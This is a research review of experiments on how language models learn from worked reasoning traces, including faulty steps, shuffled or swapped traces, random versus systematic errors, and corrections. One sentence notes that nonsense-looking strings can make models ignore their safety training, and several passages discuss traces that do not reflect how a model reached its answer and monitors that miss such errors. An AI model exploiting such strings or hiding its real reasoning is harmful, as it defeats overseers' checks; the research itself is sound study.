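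The trained models looked up one link after another in successive layers, and Yao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the number of layers must grow with the number of steps.

Larger models can do some of this without special training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, tested models on questions that combine real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. When answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

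The ability is much weaker in models the size of those in the algebra study. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, then gave them the birth years of three people and told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the second three, the best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

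### Can the model carry out the rule in one pass?

These results suggest that a model can learn a rule from final answers alone if it already represents the rule or can carry it out in a single pass, but that it fails if the error occurs in a chain of steps it would have to write out.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-3.5 could state functions with one operation but had trouble with two. Models easily learned to give false answers, which takes no chain of reasoning. They couldn't combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a familiar one. However, the explanation doesn't account for the different results for x − 1 and x + 5, though Treutlein and colleagues warn that results for individual functions are noisy.

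The closest comparison to the algebra study is Liang, Yuan and Zhou's *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, one of the three models Liu and colleagues used, to carry out chains of operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string, rotating it or removing duplicates. All the training examples were correct. The table shows the results after training on about 1,660 three-step chains.

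| Steps in the test problem | Trained on answers only | Trained with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 11.0% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 5.1% | 79.3% |

The answer-only model had trouble with chains longer than those it had trained on, as the explanation predicts. When Liang and colleagues instead trained models on single operations, the models got only 10.9% of three-step problems right without writing steps, compared with 91.8% when they wrote them. Much as with the invented facts, knowing each operation wasn't enough for the models to combine them without writing the steps.

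But the first row conflicts with any strict version of the explanation, because a three-step chain is evidently not too long in itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to carry out three operations in one pass, from about as many answers as the algebra models received. In algebra, multiplying only the second term in a bracket also leads to an answer that takes three operations, yet misconception accuracy stayed below 30%.

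Several differences could account for the gap. The symbol problems name the operations to perform, so the model doesn't have to discover them. Dividing numbers may also be harder than rearranging symbols when the model doesn't write out the steps. Finally, the algebra models had just learned the correct procedure from thousands of examples, so training on wrong answers had to override it, while the models in the symbol task had no such procedure to unlearn.

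A direct test would vary the number of steps between the error and the answer, and the symbol task suits this well. Researchers could replace one operation with a faulty version, such as a reversal that leaves the first symbol in place, and train Qwen3-4B on the final results of three-step chains. The faulty reversal would always come last in one training set, second in another and first in a third. The amount of computation would stay about the same, so any difference in results would come from the error's position. The other operations should preserve all the information in the string, because an operation such as removing duplicates could erase signs of the fault.

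Training another model on correct answers to the same problems would show how much it can compute without writing steps. If it did well and the faulty rule became harder to learn the further it was from the answer, distance would be the obstacle. If the model learned the faulty rule equally well in all three positions, the algebra failure would need another cause. Researchers could look for it by first training the model on correct worked solutions, as Liu and colleagues did, and checking whether that made the faulty rule harder to learn.

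Each model should take the test a second time and be allowed to write out its steps. If it writes out the faulty reversal, training on answers has changed the procedure it follows. If it writes a correct reversal and gets the right answer, it has learned to give the wrong answers only when asked to answer immediately.

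## Training on wrong steps that end in right answers

An algebra misconception makes both the steps and the answer wrong, so it is hard to tell what a model learns from each. Other experiments separate the two by pairing wrong steps with correct answers.

A training solution to the earlier equation, 5x = 2(4x + 3), might contain the faulty line 5x = 4x + 6 but end with the correct answer, x = −2. The step terms in the fine-tuning loss make the model more likely to write the faulty line. But −2 doesn't follow from that line, so the answer term favors a model that ignores it and works from the original equation. A model can lower both parts of the loss by writing faulty steps and giving correct answers, as long as it can find the answers without using those steps.

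### Faulty steps in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about a passage. In the first training set, each trace classified the question and then quoted the fact that answers it, and a program can check both steps. One question is who else employed Morus Hasratyan during a job at Haigazian University. The correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes a line about the History Museum of Armenia. For a second training set, the researchers replaced the category and the fact with wrong ones but kept the right answer. A third set had no traces.

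The experiments used three collections of questions: CoTemp (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real web searches) and bAbI (short reasoning puzzles). For each kind of training, the table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, then the percentage it classified correctly in its trace.

| Questions and model | Answers: no traces | Answers: correct traces | Answers: wrong traces | Classification: correct traces | Classification: wrong traces |
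|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 | 20.4 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 | 18.8 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 60.0 | 21.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 | 6.9 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 | 20.0 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6 | 17.8 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

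On CoTemp, the two small models answered best after training on wrong traces, but the larger one did not. Training on correct traces gave the best answers on MARCO, and training on answers alone gave the best on bAbI. Classification, though, was much worse after training on wrong traces in every case.

Those low classification scores mean different things. CoTemp has four categories, so a model choosing at random would be right about 25% of the time if they were equally common. A model that recognised the right category and avoided it would score close to zero. The CoTemp scores of around 20% suggest that the models mostly learned to put a category, right or wrong, in the expected place. Qwen on MARCO and Llama on bAbI scored well below chance, so they may have learned to avoid the right category.

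The results for the second step are mixed. On bAbI, the share of correctly quoted facts fell from 24.7% to zero for both models. But on MARCO, the models quoted the right text more often after training on wrong traces (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen), which is hard to explain as copying.

Training on correct traces didn't guarantee correct steps either. On bAbI, the small Llama model gave a right answer after a faulty trace on about 72% of test questions, and got both the trace and the answer right on only 23%. Answer-only training did about as well as training on either kind of trace in most cases, so the models could evidently produce most of these answers without using the steps.

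### Mazes paired with the wrong search

Traces make a much bigger difference in Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. Their models had to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls. The traces recorded the work of A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell $n$ that it discovers, A\* computes

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g$ is the number of moves from the start and $h$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly picks the unexplored cell with the lowest $f$ and looks at that cell's neighbours, until it reaches the goal. A program can replay a model's trace and catch any illegal operation, such as exploring a wall.

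Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In a *swapped* training set, they paired each maze and its correct path with the trace of a search through a different maze. On mazes without loops, models found a correct path 10.0% of the time after training on paths alone, 79.9% after training on correct traces and 83.3% after training on swapped ones. When the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, whereas the model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

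The gap was larger for models trained on mazes with loops. The model trained on correct traces scored 56.2%, and the one trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%. A second pair of models with different random starting weights scored 64.9% and 86.8%.

It is odd that irrelevant traces help at all. In the swapped data, the trace $z$ is unrelated to both the maze $x$ and the path $a$, so the best possible prediction of the path doesn't depend on it:

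$$p(a\mid x,z)=p(a\mid x)$$

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. But the irrelevant traces may also have taught the model something general about grids, or given it more tokens to compute with. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations. The answer is also a long path, so even a model that ignores its trace can build the path one move at a time.

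The benefit of swapped, irrelevant traces disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. The model solved 99.7% of similar mazes after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On a different type of maze, with long corridors, it solved 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, respectively. Only correct traces helped on the corridor mazes, but training on paths alone did best on cave-like mazes. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before, but so have many models that people fine-tune in practice.

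### Word problems with a step checker

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference trace gives:

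- 18 ilea per manatee
- 3 + 18 = 21 manatees per marsh
- 21 salivary glands per manatee
- 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee
- 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh

This counts as five operations. The program that generates the problem tracks which quantities each quantity depends on, so a checker can test every step. A trace must define names before using them, use the right inputs, do the arithmetic correctly and end with the quantity in the question. The checker would reject a fourth step that added the number of manatees to the number of ilea, even though there are also 21 salivary glands and the sum would be the same.

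The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. A model trained only on valid traces answered 98.8% of 15-operation problems correctly, and 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. On 23-operation problems, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid traces.

There were 750 such traces at 23 operations. Just over half passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. Nearly all of those used a wrong input. In 234 cases the mistake left the value unchanged, and in 119 more a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Most of the remaining invalid traces couldn't be parsed, sometimes because of a slip such as writing U for a quantity named u.

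The 31.6% figure therefore partly reflects how often mistakes are harmless in this kind of arithmetic, where zeros are common, and it doesn't show that the model reached a third of its right answers by some hidden route. However, a right answer does become weaker evidence of sound steps when problems are longer than those in training, even if every training trace was valid.

Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces while keeping the answers correct. In one version they swapped traces between problems. In others they shuffled the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of each trace's sentences. None of the resulting models wrote a trace that passed the checker. The table shows the models' accuracy.

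| Operations in the problem | Valid traces | First 10% shuffled | First 30% shuffled | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 95.4% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

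The model trained on swapped traces scored 81.7% on a test set with the same mix of lengths as the training data, where most problems were short. On problems with 15 operations, it scored 19.9%, not far above the roughly 15% a model would get by always answering zero. A model trained without traces scored higher overall, at 87.6%, so the irrelevant traces didn't help as they had in the mazes.

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences did no measurable harm, even on long problems. The method shuffles whole sentences, so it scrambles about 21% of the tokens, but the first sentence of a trace can only define a quantity that depends on no others, and the model can usually read that value straight from the problem. The rest of the trace is intact and still contains the long calculation. Shuffling 30% clearly reduced accuracy, though the model still did far better than one trained without traces. Shuffling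 entire traces reduced accuracy at 15 operations to 4.8%.

### Habits that right answers conceal

Randomly damaged steps give a model no rule to learn. Puduppully and colleagues came closer to teaching a systematic habit when they trained a model on traces that calculate every quantity in a problem, including those the question doesn't need. The extra calculations are all correct. On problems needing 15 operations, 40.2% of the model's traces left out everything unnecessary, compared with 99.9% after normal training. Since 37.8% of the problems had nothing to leave out, the model had adopted the habit almost completely. It still answered 86.5% of these problems correctly, and on problems needing 23 operations it was more accurate than the normally trained model.

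When 10% of the training traces contained only the necessary steps, the share of the model's traces with no unnecessary steps rose to 73.9%. Liu and colleagues likewise saw a large effect from adding a small proportion of correct examples to their algebra data.

The normal training data also taught an unintended habit. The question in every problem was about the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so the examples fit both the rule "calculate what the question needs" and the rule "calculate towards the end of the chain". VanLehn's pupils faced the same kind of ambiguity when they learned to borrow.

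To tell the two rules apart, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about an earlier quantity. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Most of the unnecessary steps led towards the quantity that the original question had asked about. So the model usually calculated only what the question needed, but it sometimes followed the other rule and still answered correctly, which a check of final answers would miss.

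These results mean that testing only final answers can't show whether a model has learned faults from its training traces. In the mazes, the model that never wrote a valid trace was often the more accurate one. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on correct paths raised accuracy without reliably making traces more valid.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 model-written traces that contain a reasoning error but end in a correct answer. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. The study also found that giving a monitor the reference answer doesn't help it find such errors, because the answer is right in every case.

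None of these experiments used a misconception. Researchers could test one by fine-tuning a model on algebra solutions that always expand the bracket wrongly but end in the correct value of x, then asking it to expand 2(4x + 3). If the model gave 4x + 6, the faulty rule would have spread from the written steps to a final answer. If it expanded the bracket correctly, it would have learned the faulty line only as part of the format for solving equations.

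### Does the content of the steps matter?

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes two common explanations for why written steps help. One is that the steps contain useful facts and intermediate results. The other is that the extra tokens, whatever they contain, give the model more computation before it answers.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote all three training studies above, Valmeekam and colleagues argue against reading traces as a record of thought. They accept that intermediate tokens improve answers, but deny that a reader can rely on them to judge how a model reached its answer or whether to trust that answer. They say traces may resemble human reasoning only because models imitate human text, and that making traces more readable could inspire false confidence. They recommend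 checking the answers instead.

They also suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, some added text $A$ makes a correct solution more likely:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}\mid T+A]>\Pr[\text{correct}\mid T]$$

The formula doesn't require $A$ to make sense to a person. For example, strings that look like nonsense can get models to ignore their safety training. But the formula doesn't specify whether $A$ has to contain information about the particular problem.

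For some problems it does, according to He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*. He and colleagues define a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth, such as a single pass through a transformer's layers, can reach on it. Suppose someone replaces a model's finished trace with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler. Choosing that text and then answering takes only a fixed number of passes, so

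$$\text{accuracy without the trace}\le\text{ceiling}$$

Any accuracy above the ceiling must come from what the trace contains. The proof holds for every transformer, regardless of training. But like the proof about arithmetic that Kim and Suzuki cite, it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

In these experiments, models had to combine a sequence of up to 128 operations, such as rotations of an object, with 60 possible results. Small models that wrote down each intermediate result were always right. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models trained to answer without writing intermediate results could keep track of about 8 operations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

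He and colleagues also erased the traces of larger reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Some of that loss might come from forcing the models to answer in an unfamiliar format. Shuffling the sentences of a trace barely changed accuracy, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the trace.

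The iGSM results fit this account. Swapped traces contain nothing about the problem, so a model trained on them has to work out the answer without useful steps, which it can do for four operations but not for fifteen. Puduppully and colleagues offer the same explanation. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) provides further evidence. Replacing the content of training traces with dots made models much worse at problems unlike those in training, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the benefit of traces. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), models trained on the intermediate states of a calculation could apply a rule to longer sequences than models trained only on answers could.

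The maze results fit this view less well, since irrelevant traces raised accuracy by more than 70 points. But all the mazes were the same size, so harder mazes didn't necessarily require a longer calculation, whereas longer iGSM problems do.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues don't claim that a useful trace has to be readable or faithful. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), where each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. A checker that read these numbers literally would mark them all wrong, but the program needs every one of them to compute the next term.

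A model that has learned to write a faulty step can still answer correctly if it doesn't use that step to reach its answer. It may be able to ignore its written steps on short problems, but it has to build on them on longer ones. A fault that did no harm in a test on short problems could therefore cause wrong answers on longer ones.

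## Which errors in training traces do harm

The damaged traces in the maze and iGSM experiments ended in correct answers, but much of the faulty reasoning that pupils and language models write ends in wrong answers, and developers usually discard it. Several studies have found that training on such traces does little harm, yet Liu and colleagues found that a few hundred faulty solutions can teach a model an algebra misconception. The difference depends mostly on whether the errors are random or follow a rule, and on whether later steps build on them.

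### Random errors that stay local

In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) ran the first controlled study of noise in training traces. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small language model, on 20,000 worked examples of arithmetic or of finding a list's median. A program carried out each calculation by the school method and recorded every value that changed. For 5 + 6, the trace gives the two digits, their sum and the carry.

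The researchers damaged these traces in two ways. For *static noise*, the program finished the calculation and then changed some digits or deleted some lines, so each error was local. For *dynamic noise*, it changed numbers during the calculation, so the errors carried into later steps.

Static noise in the traces did little harm to addition. The model added numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when every training example had 70% of its digits corrupted, and failed only when every example had 90% corrupted. Noise did far more harm when the model trained on answers alone. Accuracy then fell roughly linearly to zero as the share of noisy examples rose to 100%. The share of digits changed within each noisy answer made little difference, probably because even light noise makes most long answers wrong. If each digit has a 25% chance of changing, only about 6% of ten-digit answers stay correct.

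The model was less robust to noise on other tasks. When finding the median of a list with an even number of entries, it usually failed at averaging the two middle numbers if noise was high. In multiplication and division, the traces omitted the working for intermediate additions and subtractions, which the model often got wrong. Local noise seems to do more harm when a written step leaves out a lot of calculation.

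Liang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with their symbol task, in which Qwen3-4B carries out chains of operations on strings. Each step of a trace lists the operation, the string before it, the string after it and the remaining operations. The researchers replaced or deleted two of these four entries in 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps. After training on three-step chains with these errors, the model solved 90.5%, 91.7% and 90.7% of seven-step problems, respectively, compared with 88.9% after training on clean traces. The string after one step is also listed as the string before the next, so a damaged entry often has an intact copy nearby.

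Liang and colleagues damaged a single step in up to half of 30,000 solutions to word problems, either deleting the step or changing its result. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 37.7% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 79.2% to 75.7%. Qwen's drop is several times larger than the variation between its training runs, so the damaged steps did lower its accuracy, although Liang and colleagues call both models robust.

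### Why scattered errors cancel out

The fine-tuning loss explains much of this robustness. Suppose that, after a given piece of text, the training data continue with token $i$ a share $q_i$ of the time, while the model gives that token probability $p_i$. The average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$$

which is lowest when $p_i=q_i$ for every token. A model that fits its data well therefore learns how often each continuation occurs.

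Take the equation 5x = 2(4x + 3), where the next line should be 5x = 8x + 6. Imagine that 60% of the training traces have a wrong digit in place of the 8. In one data set the wrong digits are random, while in the other they all come from the misconception that multiplies only the second term. The model learns these probabilities:

| Errors in the training data | 8 (correct) | 4 (the misconception) | Each of the other eight digits |
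|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| One repeated rule | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Both data sets contain the same number of errors. But a model that always writes the most likely token will write 8 after training on the first and 4 after training on the second. In general, if a share $r$ of the examples is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over $k$ wrong values, the correct value stays in the lead as long as

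$$1-r>\frac{r}{k},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With nine wrong digits to choose from, the limit is 90%. With a single wrong value, it is 50%.

Models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. Sampling this way, the model in this example would make a mistake 60% of the time with either data set. Developers commonly use a lower "temperature", which favours likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The model would then make a mistake 20% of the time after training on random errors, but 69% of the time after training on the repeated rule.

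The 90% limit fits the addition results fairly well. The model failed completely when 90% of the digits were corrupted. That rate would make all ten digits equally common if the program always replaced a digit with a different one, though Havrilla and Iyer don't say whether it did. Accuracy began to fall at around 75%, perhaps because the correct digit's small lead is hard to detect in 20,000 noisy examples.

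Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, provide a second check with a much larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces from another model, after replacing some of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9. Here a replacement can match the original, so the correct digit remains the most common until every digit is random. With 70% of digits replaced, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%. After training on these traces, the model averaged 62.0% on four sets of mathematics problems, close to the 66.3% it reached with clean traces. With every digit replaced, it scored 2.7%.

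The calculation is only a partial explanation because it assumes that the text before the error is intact. In a trace with 70% of its digits corrupted, most of the earlier steps are damaged too. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model compensates by drawing on several earlier steps. In their example, the third step in solving a linear equation is wrong. A model that relied on that step alone might continue with a false line such as 0 = 40, but the first two steps still point to the correct fourth step and together can outweigh the third. In the addition experiment, the problem was never corrupted, so the model had at least one reliable source. Havrilla and Iyer didn't look for this mechanism inside the model, so it remains a hypothesis.

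The calculation also fails to predict the results of answer-only training. If half the answers are clean and the errors in the rest are scattered, the correct answer should still be the most likely one. But a model sees most problems only once, so it can benefit from correct answers being more common only if it finds a rule that connects different problems. Havrilla and Iyer found that 1,000 clean traces were enough for a model to learn addition from steps, but learning from answers alone took far more training. Their noise-free comparison used 100 passes through the data for answer-only training, so a model trained this way on noisy answers could have memorised many of them.

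Prompting gives a model much less data to average over than fine-tuning does. When GPT-4 was given six worked additions in its prompt, with no fine-tuning, its accuracy fell roughly linearly to zero as the share of examples with corrupted digits rose.

### Random errors that propagate

Dynamic noise did much more harm. When each new number in a calculation had more than a 50% chance of being changed, accuracy collapsed on addition, mixed arithmetic and medians. For medians, a 30% chance was enough to stop the model from reliably learning when or how to divide by two.

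Errors that propagate leave few correct values to learn from. If each new number has a 20% chance of changing and every later number depends on it, only 11% of traces are still correct after ten numbers. With local noise at the same rate, each number is correct 80% of the time, however long the trace.

Propagating errors do more harm than local ones, which is odd in one respect because a trace with propagating errors can contain more valid steps. The line after a propagating error follows from the faulty line, whereas the line after a local error usually contradicts it. The voting explanation accounts for the greater harm if the model relies on many earlier lines, since a propagating error makes those lines wrong together. Havrilla and Iyer also note that dynamic noise can make traces much longer, which may account for part of the damage.

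An algebra misconception also carries into later steps, but the model can already do the ordinary algebra in those steps, so it learns that specific misconception from the trace instead of a general tendency to make errors.

Errors also propagate when a trained model writes its own solutions. Wies and colleagues proved that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. Liang and colleagues constructed a task that comes close to this limit because a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. An error that training makes only slightly more likely can therefore matter on long problems.

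### Steps in the wrong order

Li and colleagues also split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They did not change the written solution that follows the reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on the same four sets of problems.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
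| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The paper concludes that the structure of a trace matters more than the content of its steps. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of fine-tuning, and inserting unrelated steps from correct solutions left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

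These changes were random, but they taught the models some regular habits. More than 92% of the responses from models trained on shuffled traces began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Such steps are common in the middle of a long trace, so shuffling often puts one first. Models trained on traces with inserted steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Random digits are spread over many values, but random reordering can repeatedly produce the same kind of misplaced step.

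### Traces with wrong final answers

When Li and colleagues trained a model on traces that all ended in wrong answers, its average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than with correct traces. Most of that gap comes from a set of 30 competition problems, of which the model solved nine instead of twelve. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it scored 88.6% with the wrong-answer traces and 89.2% with the correct ones.

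*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared training on human-written solutions with training on correct and incorrect solutions from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. The tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Test and fine-tuned model | Human-written | Model-written, correct answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
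|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH-500, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH-500, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 38% | 21% |

Models fine-tuned on wrong model-written solutions outperformed those fine-tuned on correct human ones in every comparison. Chandra and colleagues offer two reasons. First, model-written text is closer to what the fine-tuned model would write itself, so it is easier to learn from. When they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions, Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH-500 rose from 30% to 37%, its best result. Second, many wrong solutions are mostly right. In a sample of ten from Gemma-2-27B, six had only minor problems.

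The comparison with human solutions mixes the effects of errors and style. The last two columns isolate the effect of errors better because the same model wrote both sets. Training on wrong answers did not lower scores on GSM8K, but lowered them by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 and 17 to 20 points on Countdown. A Countdown solution has to hit the target exactly, so even a small slip makes it wrong.

Chandra and colleagues then asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached correct answers. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 12%.

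This steady decline differs from the sudden collapse in the digit experiments. Competition problems offer many possible next steps, and a small model may struggle to distinguish the correct one from the others. The flawed solutions may also share a pattern that the model can learn, such as inventing a formula whenever one is needed, even though the formulas vary.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report another apparent benefit of keeping traces with wrong answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on its own reasoning traces, shortened where a simpler model could manage with less reasoning. The model scored 50.0% on one set of competition problems and 53.3% on another after training on all 1,000 traces, but 43.3% and 33.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers.

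But the filtered set was less than half the size of the unfiltered one, and the filter mainly removed long attempts at hard problems. Each test has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems and six problems. Training on 421 traces chosen at random would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data. Matching the two sets for difficulty and length as well would isolate the effect of the wrong answers.

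### The same error every time

For their single-misconception models, Liu and colleagues used faulty solutions that all applied the same wrong rule. According to the frequency calculation, applying that rule becomes by far the most likely step.

The calculation may also explain why correct examples didn't remove the misconception. With 400 faulty solutions, the model gave the answer predicted by the second-term error on 90.2% of the equations it applies to. That error affects only two of the 16 types of equation. If the researchers had added 400 correct solutions spread evenly over all types, only 50 would have been for the affected types. The faulty line would still appear in 400 of the 450 solutions for those types, or 89%, while the other 350 correct solutions would protect accuracy on the remaining types. If all 400 correct solutions had been for the affected types, with the same prompt,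 half the solutions for those types would have been faulty.

Whether an error does harm therefore depends on how common it is among similar problems, which can be very different from its share of the whole data set. Those 400 faulty solutions would make up less than 1% of a collection of 50,000, but they could be most of its solutions to equations with brackets. A model can also learn when to make an error if a feature of the prompt, such as the style of a particular textbook, predicts a faulty solution.

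Traces from language models may contain repeated errors of this kind. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that many of the models' mistakes on iGSM problems were systematic. Their internal activations wrongly marked a quantity as necessary or as ready to calculate, sometimes before the model wrote its first step. If one model writes thousands of training traces, its mistakes could recur often enough for another model to learn them.

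Random and systematic errors in feedback also have different effects. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that systematic errors in supervision give a model an incentive to fit them. In reinforcement learning, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports 85.6% accuracy with a reliable checker, 82.2% when the checker randomly accepted half the wrong answers, and 66.9% when it accepted wrong answers numerically close enough to the right one.

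Most studies of noisy traces measure only accuracy, which is a poor way to detect a learned rule. If a misconception applied to 3% of test problems and the model followed it on 90% of those, accuracy would fall by at most 2.7 points, less than the drop Li and colleagues found with wrong final answers. Their model may have learned no misconception, but only a measure like misconception accuracy could show that.

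Researchers could test the frequency argument directly on the algebra data by varying the share of faulty solutions to bracket equations from 10% to 90% while keeping the prompts identical. The faulty solutions would all contain the same misconception for one set of models and random wrong digits in the same place for the other. If the argument is right, the first set should start writing the faulty step when it appears in about half of the solutions, while the second should keep writing the correct step until errors reach almost 90%.

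### Errors followed by corrections

A trace can also contain a mistake and then correct it. In part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, also from 2024, Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on iGSM problems whose traces included such corrections. Before each step, a program inserted a false start with a fixed probability. The false start named a quantity that the solver couldn't calculate yet and was followed by a marker for going back. In the manatee problem, a trace might begin to define the number of organs per salt marsh before working out how many manatees live there, then go back and start with the ilea.

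The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free traces to 94% when the chance of a false start was 50%. The researchers kept the total amount of training text the same, so the models trained on traces with corrections saw fewer problems.

The models seldom made these errors themselves. At a 20% error rate, a 12-step training solution would contain about three false starts, but the trained model made fewer than 0.3 per problem. Ye and colleagues explain this with much the same frequency argument. If a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half the examples are wrong, each correct option appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%. At a 50% error rate, the model went back two to four times per problem. Leaving the wrong words out of the loss reduced how often it went back but had little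 effect on accuracy.

Correcting errors was harder to learn than detecting them. A lightly fine-tuned detector could tell with 99% accuracy whether a model trained only on correct solutions had started a step too early. Having the model try again whenever the detector found an error raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA on traces that contained corrections didn't help much. Updating all the weights worked, but took about as much training as starting from scratch. Developers who add corrections only during fine-tuning may therefore benefit much less than those who include them from the start.

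These false starts were random and never led to a wrong calculation. If the same misconception came before the correction in most traces, the model would probably learn to write the misconception and then correct it. Its final answers would be right, but readers would keep seeing the error in its solutions. In that case, leaving the faulty step out of the loss should matter much more.

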